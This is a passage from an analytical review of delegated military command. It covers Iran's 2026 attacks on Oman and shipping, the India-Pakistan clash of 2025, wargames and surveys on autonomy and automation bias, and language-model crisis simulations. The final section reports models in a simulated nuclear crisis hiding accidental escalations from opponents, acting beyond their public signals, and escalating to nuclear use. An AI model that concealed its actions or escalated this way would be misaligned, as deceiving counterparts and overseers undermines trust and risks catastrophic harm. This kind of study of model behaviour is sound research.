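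Iran had already lost many of its commanders in a war in June 2025, when Israel set out to kill senior officers within the first 48 hours. Iranian missile salvos became less coordinated over the following days. Carvalho and Rego think Iran made full use of mosaic defence only in 2026 because of this experience and because it had time to prepare while American forces gathered in the region. Mohan found no strong public evidence that the Guard had ever rehearsed having all 31 commands fight without direction from Tehran.

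Iranian forces kept firing after the deaths of 28 February, but analysts drew opposite conclusions. Mohan takes the continued launches as evidence that the provinces could fight on their own. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought the scale of the barrages implied that Iran's command system was still working, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. Coordinated salvos later gave way to sporadic launches, which could mean either that commanders had lost touch with one another or that a well-directed force was running out of launchers.

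### The attacks on Duqm in March

On 1 March, two drones attacked the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. One hit workers' housing and injured a foreign worker, and debris from the other fell near fuel tanks, according to Shafaq News' *Oman faces first recorded attack amid regional tensions* (2026).

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, disowned the attack in an interview with Al Jazeera. "What happened in Oman was not our choice," he said, in the version Mishra gives in *'Not our choice'*. He described Iran's units as "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were acting on general instructions given in advance. He added that the leadership had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. Araghchi used this command structure to excuse the attack to a friendly neighbour, but he also presented it to Iran's enemies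 as a strength, boasting on social media on 1 March that decentralised defence allowed Iran to decide when and how the war would end.

Later accounts made Araghchi's excuse stronger than it was. The Soufan Center paraphrases him as blaming units that could not be directly reached, and Mohan puts similar words in quotation marks, but those words do not appear in the passages quoted by Mishra and RFE/RL. A somewhat isolated unit may still receive a new order, and Araghchi's remark about telling the forces to be careful implies that some orders were getting through.

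On 3 March several drones attacked the fuel tanks at Duqm and hit one of them, according to the Omani news agency, as reported in *Újabb front* (2026) by the Hungarian outlet hirado.hu. The port was an important supply point for the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. The leadership's warning to be careful might not have reached the unit responsible. The unit might also have received the warning and decided that it still allowed an attack on a port supplying the carrier.

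Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile on 4 March, and Azerbaijan accused Iran the next day of firing drones at an airport. According to RFE/RL, the head of Iran's armed forces denied both attacks in unusually direct terms. Unlike Araghchi over Oman, he did not blame isolated units.

An Iranian president's assurances to neighbouring states are hard to use as a test of whether the leadership controls the Revolutionary Guard. In a Modern Diplomacy essay, the public affairs consultant Eitan Charnoff describes a sequence he calls hypothetical. A president announces a ceasefire, another member of the interim leadership says that heavy strikes will continue, and the Guard endorses the president's words but keeps every American base in the region on its target list. Charnoff blames such contradictions on the decentralised command structure. But all the Arab Gulf monarchies host American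 forces, so the Guard's exception would permit attacks on any of them. The Guard could therefore appear to break the president's promise even while obeying orders.

### From the ceasefire to the attack on three ships

A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the two countries signed a memorandum of understanding that Pakistan had helped negotiate. Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him as supreme leader in March. Gharagozlou (2026) reports in *Iran's hardliners threaten to spoil the regime's victory lap* that a message attributed to Mojtaba said he "held a different view" but had authorised the deal because its negotiators accepted responsibility for it. An influential hardline faction had tried to wreck the deal throughout the talks.

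On 25 June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran and the United States then exchanged strikes for several days before agreeing to halt them and resume talks, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). The agreement lasted little more than a week.

On 7 July Iranian forces fired on three commercial ships in the strait and set a Qatari gas tanker on fire. Fassihi's New York Times report, *How Iranian hard-liners prevailed and sabotaged peace deal with US*, gives the fullest account of who decided to attack, based largely on interviews with anonymous officials and members of the Guard. President Masoud Pezeshkian telephoned the Guard's new commander, General Ahmad Vahidi, who said he had neither authorised the attack nor known of it beforehand. Officials told Pezeshkian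 that field commanders had used an order allowing them to attack, without central command's approval, any ship that violated Iran's control of the strait.

If this is true, the attack was probably what Bouchard calls an unanticipated authorised action, one that was within the commanders' orders but surprised much of the leadership. But three of Fassihi's sources said that official inquiries traced the decision to Hossein Taeb, a cleric and former intelligence chief who opposed the peace deal. If they are right, a standing order written for defending the strait gave a political faction the means to restart a war, much as the plotters in Manchuria used their army's freedom of action in 1931.

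Iranian officials told Washington within hours that rogue operators were responsible, but the United States still bombed Iran by the next morning. Washington had accepted Iraq's explanation for the attack on the Stark in 1987, but it was friendly to Iraq then. It was much less likely to trust an explanation from Iran, which it had bombed ten days earlier after another attack on a ship.

The Guard later rejected the explanation. Its spokesman, General Hossein Mohebi, said on 14 October that the attack was a response to American violations of the memorandum and that nobody could ignore the chain of command, according to *Who Authorized Iranian Strikes Against U.S. Vessels?*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI). AGSI calls the targets US Navy vessels, but Fassihi describes them as commercial ships.

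Two days later a senior cleric, Ahmad Khatami, defended the attack differently, saying that a combatant had struck three ships because he saw them taking a forbidden route. Khatami was praising the fighter and may have had no inside knowledge. But his version fits the standing order described by Fassihi's sources better than a decision made in Tehran. It is also compatible with Mohebi's account, since a commander who uses authority he has been given is acting within the chain of command.

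### Oman again in July

Araghchi met Omani officials in Muscat on Saturday 11 July to discuss the security of the strait. Within a day there were reports of Iranian strikes on Oman, and Hilotin (2026), in *Iran's chain-of-command in chaos?*, asked whether a single chain of command was directing both the diplomacy and the attacks. The sequence looks less strange given that the United States struck Iran early on Sunday, after an attack on a container ship, and the Guard described its own strikes that day as retaliation.

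The Guard claimed these strikes and listed three phases, the third being the attack on carrier support facilities at Duqm, according to Xinhua's *IRGC says it hits US bases in Jordan, Qatar, Oman* (2026). Tabnak, an Iranian news site, named the Guard's aerospace forces as the attackers in *IRGC pounds US logistics hub in Oman*. A joint announcement covering targets in several countries is hard to reconcile with isolated provincial units acting on old instructions. The list did not include the drone strikes on Musandam, the Omani territory beside the strait, so the case for central direction is weaker there.

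Oman summoned Iran's ambassador (Xinhua, *Oman summons Iranian ambassador over drone attacks*, 2026), but the strikes continued. The Guard said on 13 July that it had hit radar systems in Oman (Sio, *Iran says it struck US military facilities in Bahrain*, 2026), and President Donald Trump declared the memorandum "over". On 17 July the Guard said it had targeted two more radar sites in Oman (Altawell, *Iran's IRGC says it targeted radar sites in Oman*, 2026).

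### August to December

American strikes on Iranian territory then stopped for about a month. When they resumed at the end of August, Iran promised a "decisive response" and fired missiles, according to AFP's *US attacks island in Hormuz; Iran retaliates with missiles* (2026). In September Iran repeatedly targeted American naval vessels for the first time, and the United States blew up at least eight Iranian oil tankers.

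In November Iranian state media announced that the Guard's navy had destroyed navigation equipment on Oman's Didamar Island that helped tankers use a route Iran had forbidden. Satellite images showed scorch marks near the equipment two days before the announcement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Iran Hits Omani Island That Guides Tankers Through Hormuz's 'Unauthorized' Southern Route* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. The delay is consistent with Tehran having ordered the attack or having adopted it afterwards. By late that month the Guard was publicly presenting its escalation as central policy. ABNA's *Iran can strike enemy vessels at long distances, IRGC deputy commander says* reports his statement that a "high command of the war" had decided to extend operations beyond the region if the enemy continued.

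Talks had made little progress by December. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait, and on 29 November the Guard reported that two more tankers had struck mines, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). On 4 December Pezeshkian said that Iran remained open to talks. An American F-16 crashed near the strait the same day, and Trump said he did not know whether enemy fire or a technical fault had brought it down, according to *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới* in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong.

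### Loss of control or a convenient excuse

Iran's political leaders may have lost control of the units that attacked neighbours and shipping, or they may have intended the attacks and used "independent units" as an excuse so they could keep talking to Oman. The evidence differs from one attack to another.

| Attack | Evidence for local or factional action | Evidence for central intention |
|---|---|---|
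| Duqm, 1 and 3 March | Many senior leaders had just died, and Araghchi disowned the first attack | The port supplied an American carrier, and the second attack followed a warning about targets |
| Three ships, 7 July | The Guard's commander reportedly knew nothing, and its headquarters never claimed the attack | The Guard later said that the chain of command had held |
| Duqm, 12 July | The foreign minister had been in Muscat the day before | The Guard announced it as one phase of a wider retaliation |
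| Omani radar sites, 13 and 17 July | None reported | The Guard claimed both attacks |

The Guard's leadership almost certainly intended the July strikes on Duqm and the radar sites. The strikes also make the March excuse less believable, because they show that the Guard regarded Duqm as a legitimate target. But the Guard may have begun to regard the port as a target only after the war had widened. A local commander could also have chosen it in March for the same reason headquarters chose it in July.

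The second attack on Duqm, on 3 March, does not settle whether the leadership wanted to hit the port, because a unit working from old instructions might well have attacked it twice. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an observer first considers the two explanations equally likely, and puts the chance of another attack within days at 60 per cent if the leadership wanted to hit the port and 30 per cent if units were acting alone. The second attack should then raise the observer's belief in central intention from 50 to 67 per cent.

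The attack on the three ships is the best candidate for a loss of control. Fassihi's sources agree that it surprised President Pezeshkian and the Guard's commander, but generals also told Pezeshkian privately that the supreme leader had approved it, and Pezeshkian demanded proof. "Political control" is ambiguous here because the Guard answers to the supreme leader, not the president. The attack could have defied the elected government while following the wishes of the supreme leader, who alone is entitled to order it.

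Everyone quoted had something to gain. Officials trying to save the memorandum wanted Washington to believe that rogue commanders were responsible, and the Guard's spokesman did not want to admit that his force was undisciplined. Vahidi's denial is a little more persuasive because it was embarrassing to admit that his men had restarted a war without his knowledge, but it also spared him the blame.

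Documents could separate the two explanations. The March instructions would show whether they named Duqm or excluded Oman. Message records would show whether Tehran told the responsible units to stop and whether they acknowledged the order. Launch records would identify who fired, and a provincial drone team would suggest more local freedom than a central missile unit. Disciplinary files would also help, but the public evidence on discipline so far is that the supreme leader appointed Taeb to command the Basij after the July attack. Leaders do not usually promote someone who has sabotaged their policy, unless they are too weak to punish him or did not really object to what he did.

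### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India's government also said publicly that it had given its armed forces wide discretion, but in very different circumstances. Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. A week later Prime Minister Narendra Modi told his military chiefs that they had "complete operational freedom" to choose the method, targets and timing of a response, according to Indian officials.

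India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir early on 7 May, fifteen days after the killings. It called the sites terrorist infrastructure and said it had hit no military facilities. The armed forces therefore seem to have been free to act only within a political limit, although Indian officers have given different accounts of it. Captain Shiv Kumar, a defence attaché, told a seminar in June that political leaders had at first forbidden attacks on Pakistani military targets, and that India lost aircraft as a result. The Indian embassy in Jakarta said reports had taken his words out of context. In August the head of the air force, Air Chief Marshal A. P. Singh, said the government had imposed no restrictions and the forces had set their own limits.

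Pakistani fighters engaged Indian aircraft during the night of the strikes, before Pakistan's National Security Committee met that morning and authorised the armed forces to retaliate. Drone attacks and artillery fire continued for the next three days. Early on 10 May, India hit several Pakistani air bases, and within hours Pakistan launched missiles and drones at Indian bases. India had taken two weeks to launch its first strikes, but the two sides were now escalating within a single morning.

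That afternoon the two countries used a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, the senior officers who oversee current operations. India's foreign ministry later said that Pakistan's request to talk arrived at 12:37 p.m. and that technical trouble on the line delayed the call. The generals spoke at 3:35 and agreed to stop all firing at 5:00, which left 85 minutes for the orders to reach units along the front. Each side accused the other of violations that evening, but the fighting died down overnight. The generals spoke again on 12 May and agreed to consider reducing the number of troops near the border.

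The telephone line between the two directors of operations gave India and Pakistan a way to carry out a ceasefire once they had decided on one. Each general spoke for a known chain of command and could name an hour at which his side would stop firing. The line did not bring about the decision itself. India's director, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that he had tried to contact his counterpart after the first strikes and had been refused and warned of retaliation. By 10 May American officials were pressing both governments, although India insists that the two sides reached the agreement directly.

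India delegated authority again after the ceasefire, when its army chief gave commanders on the western border full authority on 11 May to respond with force to any violation. The army announced this publicly, and the ceasefire held. Giving commanders permission to shoot back therefore does not necessarily restart a war, at least when both sides know the rule and neither government wants to keep fighting.

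Pakistan's reforms afterwards centralised command, the opposite of Iran's approach. Mohan notes that Pakistan set up an Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025, which put conventional missiles under unified control. He thinks Pakistan is unlikely to copy mosaic defence, because its army has a centralised culture and it has no separate force like the Guard. A central command makes it easier to halt missile fire but also gives an enemy a more valuable headquarters to attack.

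### Whether delegation makes a war harder to stop

Delegation makes it easier for a war to widen, because one commander can bring in another country or break a truce. A halt requires every commander to receive the order and obey it. If each of Iran's 31 provincial commands independently had a 95 per cent chance of receiving and obeying the order on the first day, the chance that all of them would stop is 0.95^31, or about 20 per cent. A single headquarters with the same reliability would have a 95 per cent chance of stopping the fighting. Mosaic defence also makes a halt harder because its instructions are for units that have lost contact with Tehran, and an order cancelling them has to travel over the same broken links.

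The pauses in the war show that Iran's forces could stop. The ceasefire in April led to a signed memorandum in June, and the agreement at the end of June halted several days of strikes. This counts against Charnoff's claim that such a force "cannot be steered toward an exit". But delegation seems to have made the pauses fragile, since a single standing order was enough to end one of them, according to Fassihi's sources.

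Revoking such an order also requires someone whose authority nobody disputes. Fassihi reports that the new supreme leader had not appeared in public or spoken since taking office. For one meeting in May, officials drove President Pezeshkian around in an ambulance with blacked-out windows while a man on a screen claimed to pass messages between him and the supreme leader. Pezeshkian later confided that he was not sure the messages had come from the leader or reached him. Iran did not have the rival claimants to command that Feaver and Geers feared, but its officials disagreed about what their one recognised leader had ordered. The strikes that killed the new leader's father may have done more to prevent a settlement than the delegation that kept Iran fighting afterwards.

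Much of the later deadlock came from political disagreement that full control over every missile battery would not have resolved. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, said in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) that each side was defining an end to the war in terms the other could not accept. India and Pakistan, by contrast, had fought for four days over limited aims, and both could claim success when they stopped.

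The two conflicts differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of delegation, and their military archives are closed. Historians still dispute how much authority General Pliyev had in Cuba, even though many Soviet documents are now open. The published accounts of Iran's war also cover mainly the commanders who fired. Nobody outside Iran knows how many others had the same standing order and a ship within range on 7 July but did not fire.

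## Wargames and surveys with human participants

Researchers can give two groups of people the same imaginary crisis but change one feature for one group, such as how tightly orders restrict commanders. They can't do this with a real war such as Iran's. In a wargame, players act as governments or military staffs, choose moves in turn and deal with the results. In a survey experiment, each person reads a short scenario and answers questions alone. If researchers assign enough people at random to different versions, a difference in their choices probably comes from the difference between the versions. Researchers can rarely make this comparison from archives, because leaders who delegated more may also have faced greater danger.

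*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes a disagreement over how to study crises at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. RAND's quantitative analysts modelled deterrence with game theory and economics, while its social scientists wanted to know how people use intuition and judgement. RAND's best-known recent game on autonomous weapons is closer to the social scientists' approach.

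### RAND's game with machines on both sides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) reports on an early exploratory wargame. In its scenario, China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four countries had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could cause escalation at machine speed.

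According to an account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan, the Americans and Japanese mostly kept people in the loop and sent unmanned systems to the scene, while China left many battlefield decisions to AI but had human crews in more of its forces there.

After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China only watched. China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which made no sense to the American players. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship was lost. China also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan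 and the United States responded by sinking a Chinese submarine with its crew. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the sequence of moves in the Japanese account points at least as much to misunderstanding. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacking unmanned targets carried little risk. Wong recalled that the game changed after the first deaths, which came from an attack by the side that had kept people in charge of its decisions.

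Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is a version of Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, since a ship that fires automatically is more dangerous to approach. But the signal works only if an opponent notices the setting and understands it, and China's reaction to the exercise showed no sign that it was impressed. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

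RAND inferred that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are at the scene. People can stop to think, and losing a machine gives them less reason to retaliate. *Wargame of Drones* proposes a similar "logic of remote-controlled restraint", in which replacing crewed aircraft with drones helps keep a crisis from spreading. This restraint had limits in RAND's game, where the loss of unmanned aircraft finally led Japan and the United States to sink a crewed submarine. Their caution also left China to decide when to escalate.

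The game cannot show that the mix of people and machines caused these results. The side that relied on AI was also the side trying to impose its will on the region, and a different group of players might have ignored the blockade. A single game is one observation, however many moves it contains. War on the Rocks notes that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are normal in wargaming. A game played once can still show how players reach decisions and reveal a path to war that planners had not considered.

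The Center for a New American Security later ran a tabletop game with the Hoover Institution on how to avoid such accidents. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the participants concluded the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and unmanned vessels even if China rejected or broke them. This goes further than the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which depended on both navies cooperating. The recommendation is based on the judgement of experts who played the game, not on a measured reduction in accidents.

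### When a rival's software is unknown

*Algorithmic Stability*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, criticises earlier work for relying on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames that did not test its claims. CSIS ran two games in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played a fictional nuclear-armed state defending an ally against a nuclear-armed rival, whose moves the designers had fixed in advance.

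CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other knew that the rival had AI but not how the rival used it. The crisis became more violent over three rounds, from a dispute to a limited strike that killed four of the players' own military advisers, and then to conventional attacks across the region.

The groups did not differ significantly in how severe their first responses were, which parts of the rival's forces they wanted to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. But in the third round, the group that knew less chose a significantly stronger conventional response. Its members argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a forceful response would make up for their lack of information.

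CSIS treats the similar results in the early rounds as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory. But both groups faced a rival with AI, so the game tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI, not the effect of the AI itself. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI.

With so few players, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that no difference exists. If 30 per cent of people like those in one group would choose a severe response, and 70 per cent of people like those in the other, a comparison of 14 people with 15 would still fail to detect the difference about half the time. Players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their answers were not fully independent. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, but its purpose was to compare them with language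 models.

The single significant result also needs caution because CSIS made at least six comparisons. Even if AI knowledge had no effect, six independent comparisons would have about a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5 per cent level. The finding is plausible, since a government that cannot tell how a rival makes decisions may prepare for the worst, but it needs another test.

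The players' discussions provide information about delegation that the statistics do not. Those who knew about the rival's AI discussed attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Some players in the other group worried that cutting the rival's communications would leave its software giving advice based on old information. Iran's commanders could also have relied on old information in 2026 if they lost contact with Tehran.

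### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might give a machine the power to retaliate to convince an opponent that it could not back down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such a threat would work. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Everyone read a vague warning from President Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one version of the threat, the Russian military would launch on Putin's order. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected the NATO attack.

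The explicit threats had a clear effect on the public, while adding automation had a less consistent one. In the first survey, 35 per cent of people thought a nuclear attack more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft despite the risk fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable than the human one? | Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? | Did it seem more likely to cause an accidental launch? |
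|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No significant difference | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference | Yes, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale | No significant difference |

In the first survey, some respondents read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, while others read that Putin would. This wording may have widened the gap between the two groups' responses by reminding people that Putin could change his mind. Schwartz and Horowitz removed both statements from the later surveys, making them a stricter test.

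The members of Parliament put the chance of a nuclear attack at about 39 per cent on average, whether a person or a machine would launch it. Yet they were slightly less willing to defy the threat when a machine would launch the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have felt less certain of their estimates in that case, or thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The survey does not directly support either explanation.

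These results give governments some reason to consider automating a nuclear threat, but real opponents would be harder to convince. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to prove that its secret software was running and that it could not simply switch the system off. Participants also said what they would support as individuals, with no allies to consult and no Russian reply to consider. Sitting members of Parliament are unusually senior participants for an experiment, but few of them would ever advise a prime minister on a nuclear threat.

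A machine with launch authority could also become a target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargames by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues in which some groups could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this option launched a nuclear attack. Some of them might have done so without it, so the figure alone does not show that the option caused the attacks.

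### Following a machine's advice

Most military AI advises a person who makes the decision, so its effect depends on whether people notice when the advice is wrong. As late as 2022, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg wrote in *Algorithms and Influence* that relatively little research had explored whether and how AI affects military decisions. Later work has tested for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

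*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. All participants were 26 or younger and had attended university. They had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They could change their answer after receiving advice, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers chose at random whether the advice came from an AI system or a human analyst, and whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested or was still in training.

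In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and sex, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

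Military education may explain why the West Point cadets were more careful than the public about following wrong advice, but the experiment cannot establish this because the researchers randomised the advice, not who went to West Point. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more common. The cadets knew more about AI, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for the other differences. Cadets may have been more careful for another reason, such as practice at making decisions or confidence in their own judgement.

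Across all the rounds, cadets changed their answers about as often with AI advice (6.5 per cent of cases) as with human advice (6.1 per cent). They paid more attention to testing, changing 8.5 per cent of answers when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not. Giving weight to a label about testing is sensible if the label is accurate, but it would be dangerous if the armed forces had tested a system only on cases unlike the one the crew faces.

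The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. This figure is probably misleading, though a true rate that high would be a serious fault, like that of the Vincennes crew, who disregarded correct altitude readings. The 702 members of the public each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, which gives roughly 1,580 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 1,592 rounds, so it seems to cover nearly every easier round with advice, even those in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of AI from confidence in a first answer.

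### Short decision time

The aircraft experiment gave participants either ten or seven seconds, but it does not isolate the effect of time. The researchers also hid more of the aircraft in the seven-second rounds, and those rounds always came last. A person who did worse in them might have been short of time, unable to see the tail, or tired.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three online experiments on civilian tasks in which people relied more on algorithmic advice, relative to advice from other people, as a task became harder. This suggests that if a short deadline makes identification harder, a crew may rely more on its software when it has the least time to check it. But a hard task is not the same as a short deadline, and participants did not risk death by waiting.

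A short deadline puts people under pressure and also leaves them less time to gather information. A better test would separate these two effects. Researchers could give one group one minute and a single sensor reading, a second group six minutes with the same reading, and a third group six minutes with a second, independent reading. Suppose, as an invented result, that 40 per cent of the first group fired at a harmless aircraft, 35 per cent of the second and 15 per cent of the third. Pressure would account for 5 percentage points and missing information for 20, so better sensors would help more than training people to stay calm.

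### Who gets the blame

Leaders may also respond differently to the same attack depending on who they think ordered it. President Johnson's restraint after the first Gulf of Tonkin attack and the US government's restraint after the attack on the USS Stark fit this idea, but both also had other causes.

The games and surveys described here do not settle the question either, because none kept the attack the same while changing only who was responsible. RAND's players reacted strongly to human deaths, but the attacks also became larger as the game went on. The British participants judged how likely an accidental launch was, not how they would respond to one.

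An experiment could describe the same missile strike, with the same number of deaths, and vary whether the government, a local commander or an automated system ordered it, or it was launched by accident. It would also have to vary how participants learned who or what was responsible. People may forgive an accident that their own intelligence service has confirmed and still want to retaliate when the only evidence is the attacker's word. Delegation might even make them angrier, if they blame a government for giving a commander or a machine the power to fire.

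## Crisis simulations played by language models

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can play the same crisis hundreds of times, far more often than human players can. Researchers use these simulations to see how readily models escalate when acting as national leaders, partly because armed forces have begun to use similar models for planning and analysis.

### How a model plays a national leader

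A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A researcher can make it play a president by writing a prompt that describes the country, its aims and forces, the events so far and a list of permitted actions. The model replies with some reasoning and the name of an action. An ordinary program finds that name in the reply, works out the effects and writes them into the next prompt. The model "chooses" a missile strike only in the sense that it produces the name of that action. It retains nothing between turns except what the new prompt repeats.

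### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in a simulated nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two sides were invented countries loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army.

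On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would do. Both sides moved at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their signals. GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced in about three-quarters of turns, and Gemini did so in half. Claude reliably followed its signals at low levels of conflict but usually went further than it had announced once its actions reached nuclear levels.

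The prompts also gave each leader a personality. They described one of the two, Premier Beta, as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, so some of the erratic play that Payne attributes to Gemini may have come from the prompts. He replies that the models kept their own styles whichever side they played.

Payne scored actions on a scale of 30 steps. The models saw only verbal descriptions, not the numbers.

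| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest up to all-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Make several tactical nuclear strikes |
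| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the enemy's capital and population centres |

The numbers only rank the actions and don't measure the amount of violence, so 900 is not five times as bad as 180. Even the ranking is debatable, because the threats at 850 and 950 rank above actual nuclear strikes at 450 and 725. A model that moves from 725 to 850 has escalated on this scale, though its new action may kill fewer people.

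No model chose any of the eight concessions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may make models unable to give way, or that they treat every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession would normally have lost territory, because the game awarded territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions.

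### Accidents that nobody admitted

When a model chose an action at the nuclear end of the scale, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that action with one up to three steps higher. The program notified only the side whose action it had replaced. Payne meant these accidents to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorised action, which makes them the closest thing in the tournament to Bouchard's decoupling. The leaders played by the models otherwise had no subordinates who could misread or exceed an order.

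Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Although prompted to consider telling their opponents about these accidents, the models never did. Some of their private explanations included the idea that an accident might help by making them look reckless. Iraq, by contrast, apologised promptly for the attack on the Stark, and Iran's foreign minister disowned the first attack on Duqm.

Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. Payne sees this as a well-known human error, the tendency to explain other people's actions by their character instead of their circumstances. But the models often deliberately went further than they had signaled, so an opponent had little reason to suspect an accident that nobody had admitted.

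### The deadline result

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. Payne recorded the highest level each model reached in each game. GPT-5.2's median was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games, while Claude's was near 850 in both.

| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline | Wins against other models, open-ended | Wins against other models, deadline |
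|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The averages suggest a less dramatic interpretation than the medians do. GPT-5.2 was unusually restrained in the open-ended games, and under a deadline it became about as aggressive as the other two models, whose behaviour hardly changed.

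GPT-5.2 played in five of the nine open-ended games, taking both sides in one, and in eight of the twelve deadline games, so its medians rest on only six and eight results. The difference between them is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the highest level it reached in any open-ended game was 450, and it reached at least 450 in every deadline game.

Simulated accidents inflated the second median. GPT-5.2 reached 1000, the level for strategic nuclear war, in two games, but it had chosen 950 and 725 on those turns and the program raised both. Using the levels it chose lowers the median from 900 to about 790, provided it chose nothing higher elsewhere in those games. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, on the fourth turn of one game.

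### What the deadline measured

A deadline in this tournament was the turn on which the game ended and the side with more territory won. It did not shorten the time a model had to think, since every turn had the same three steps and no time limit. The result is therefore not direct evidence about the effects of short decision times, such as when a captain has six minutes to identify an aircraft.

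A leader who is losing in an open-ended crisis can wait for the position to improve, and has to live with any retaliation for a rash move. On the last turn of a game with a deadline, waiting means certain defeat for the losing player, and the opponent has no turn left in which to retaliate. In one game, GPT-5.2 justified a nuclear strike partly by arguing that "there is no future turn to recover". Real governments still exist the day after a deadline, so they have more reason to hold back. The nearest historical parallel is Germany in 1914, whose leaders, in Copeland's account, preferred to fight before Russia became too strong.

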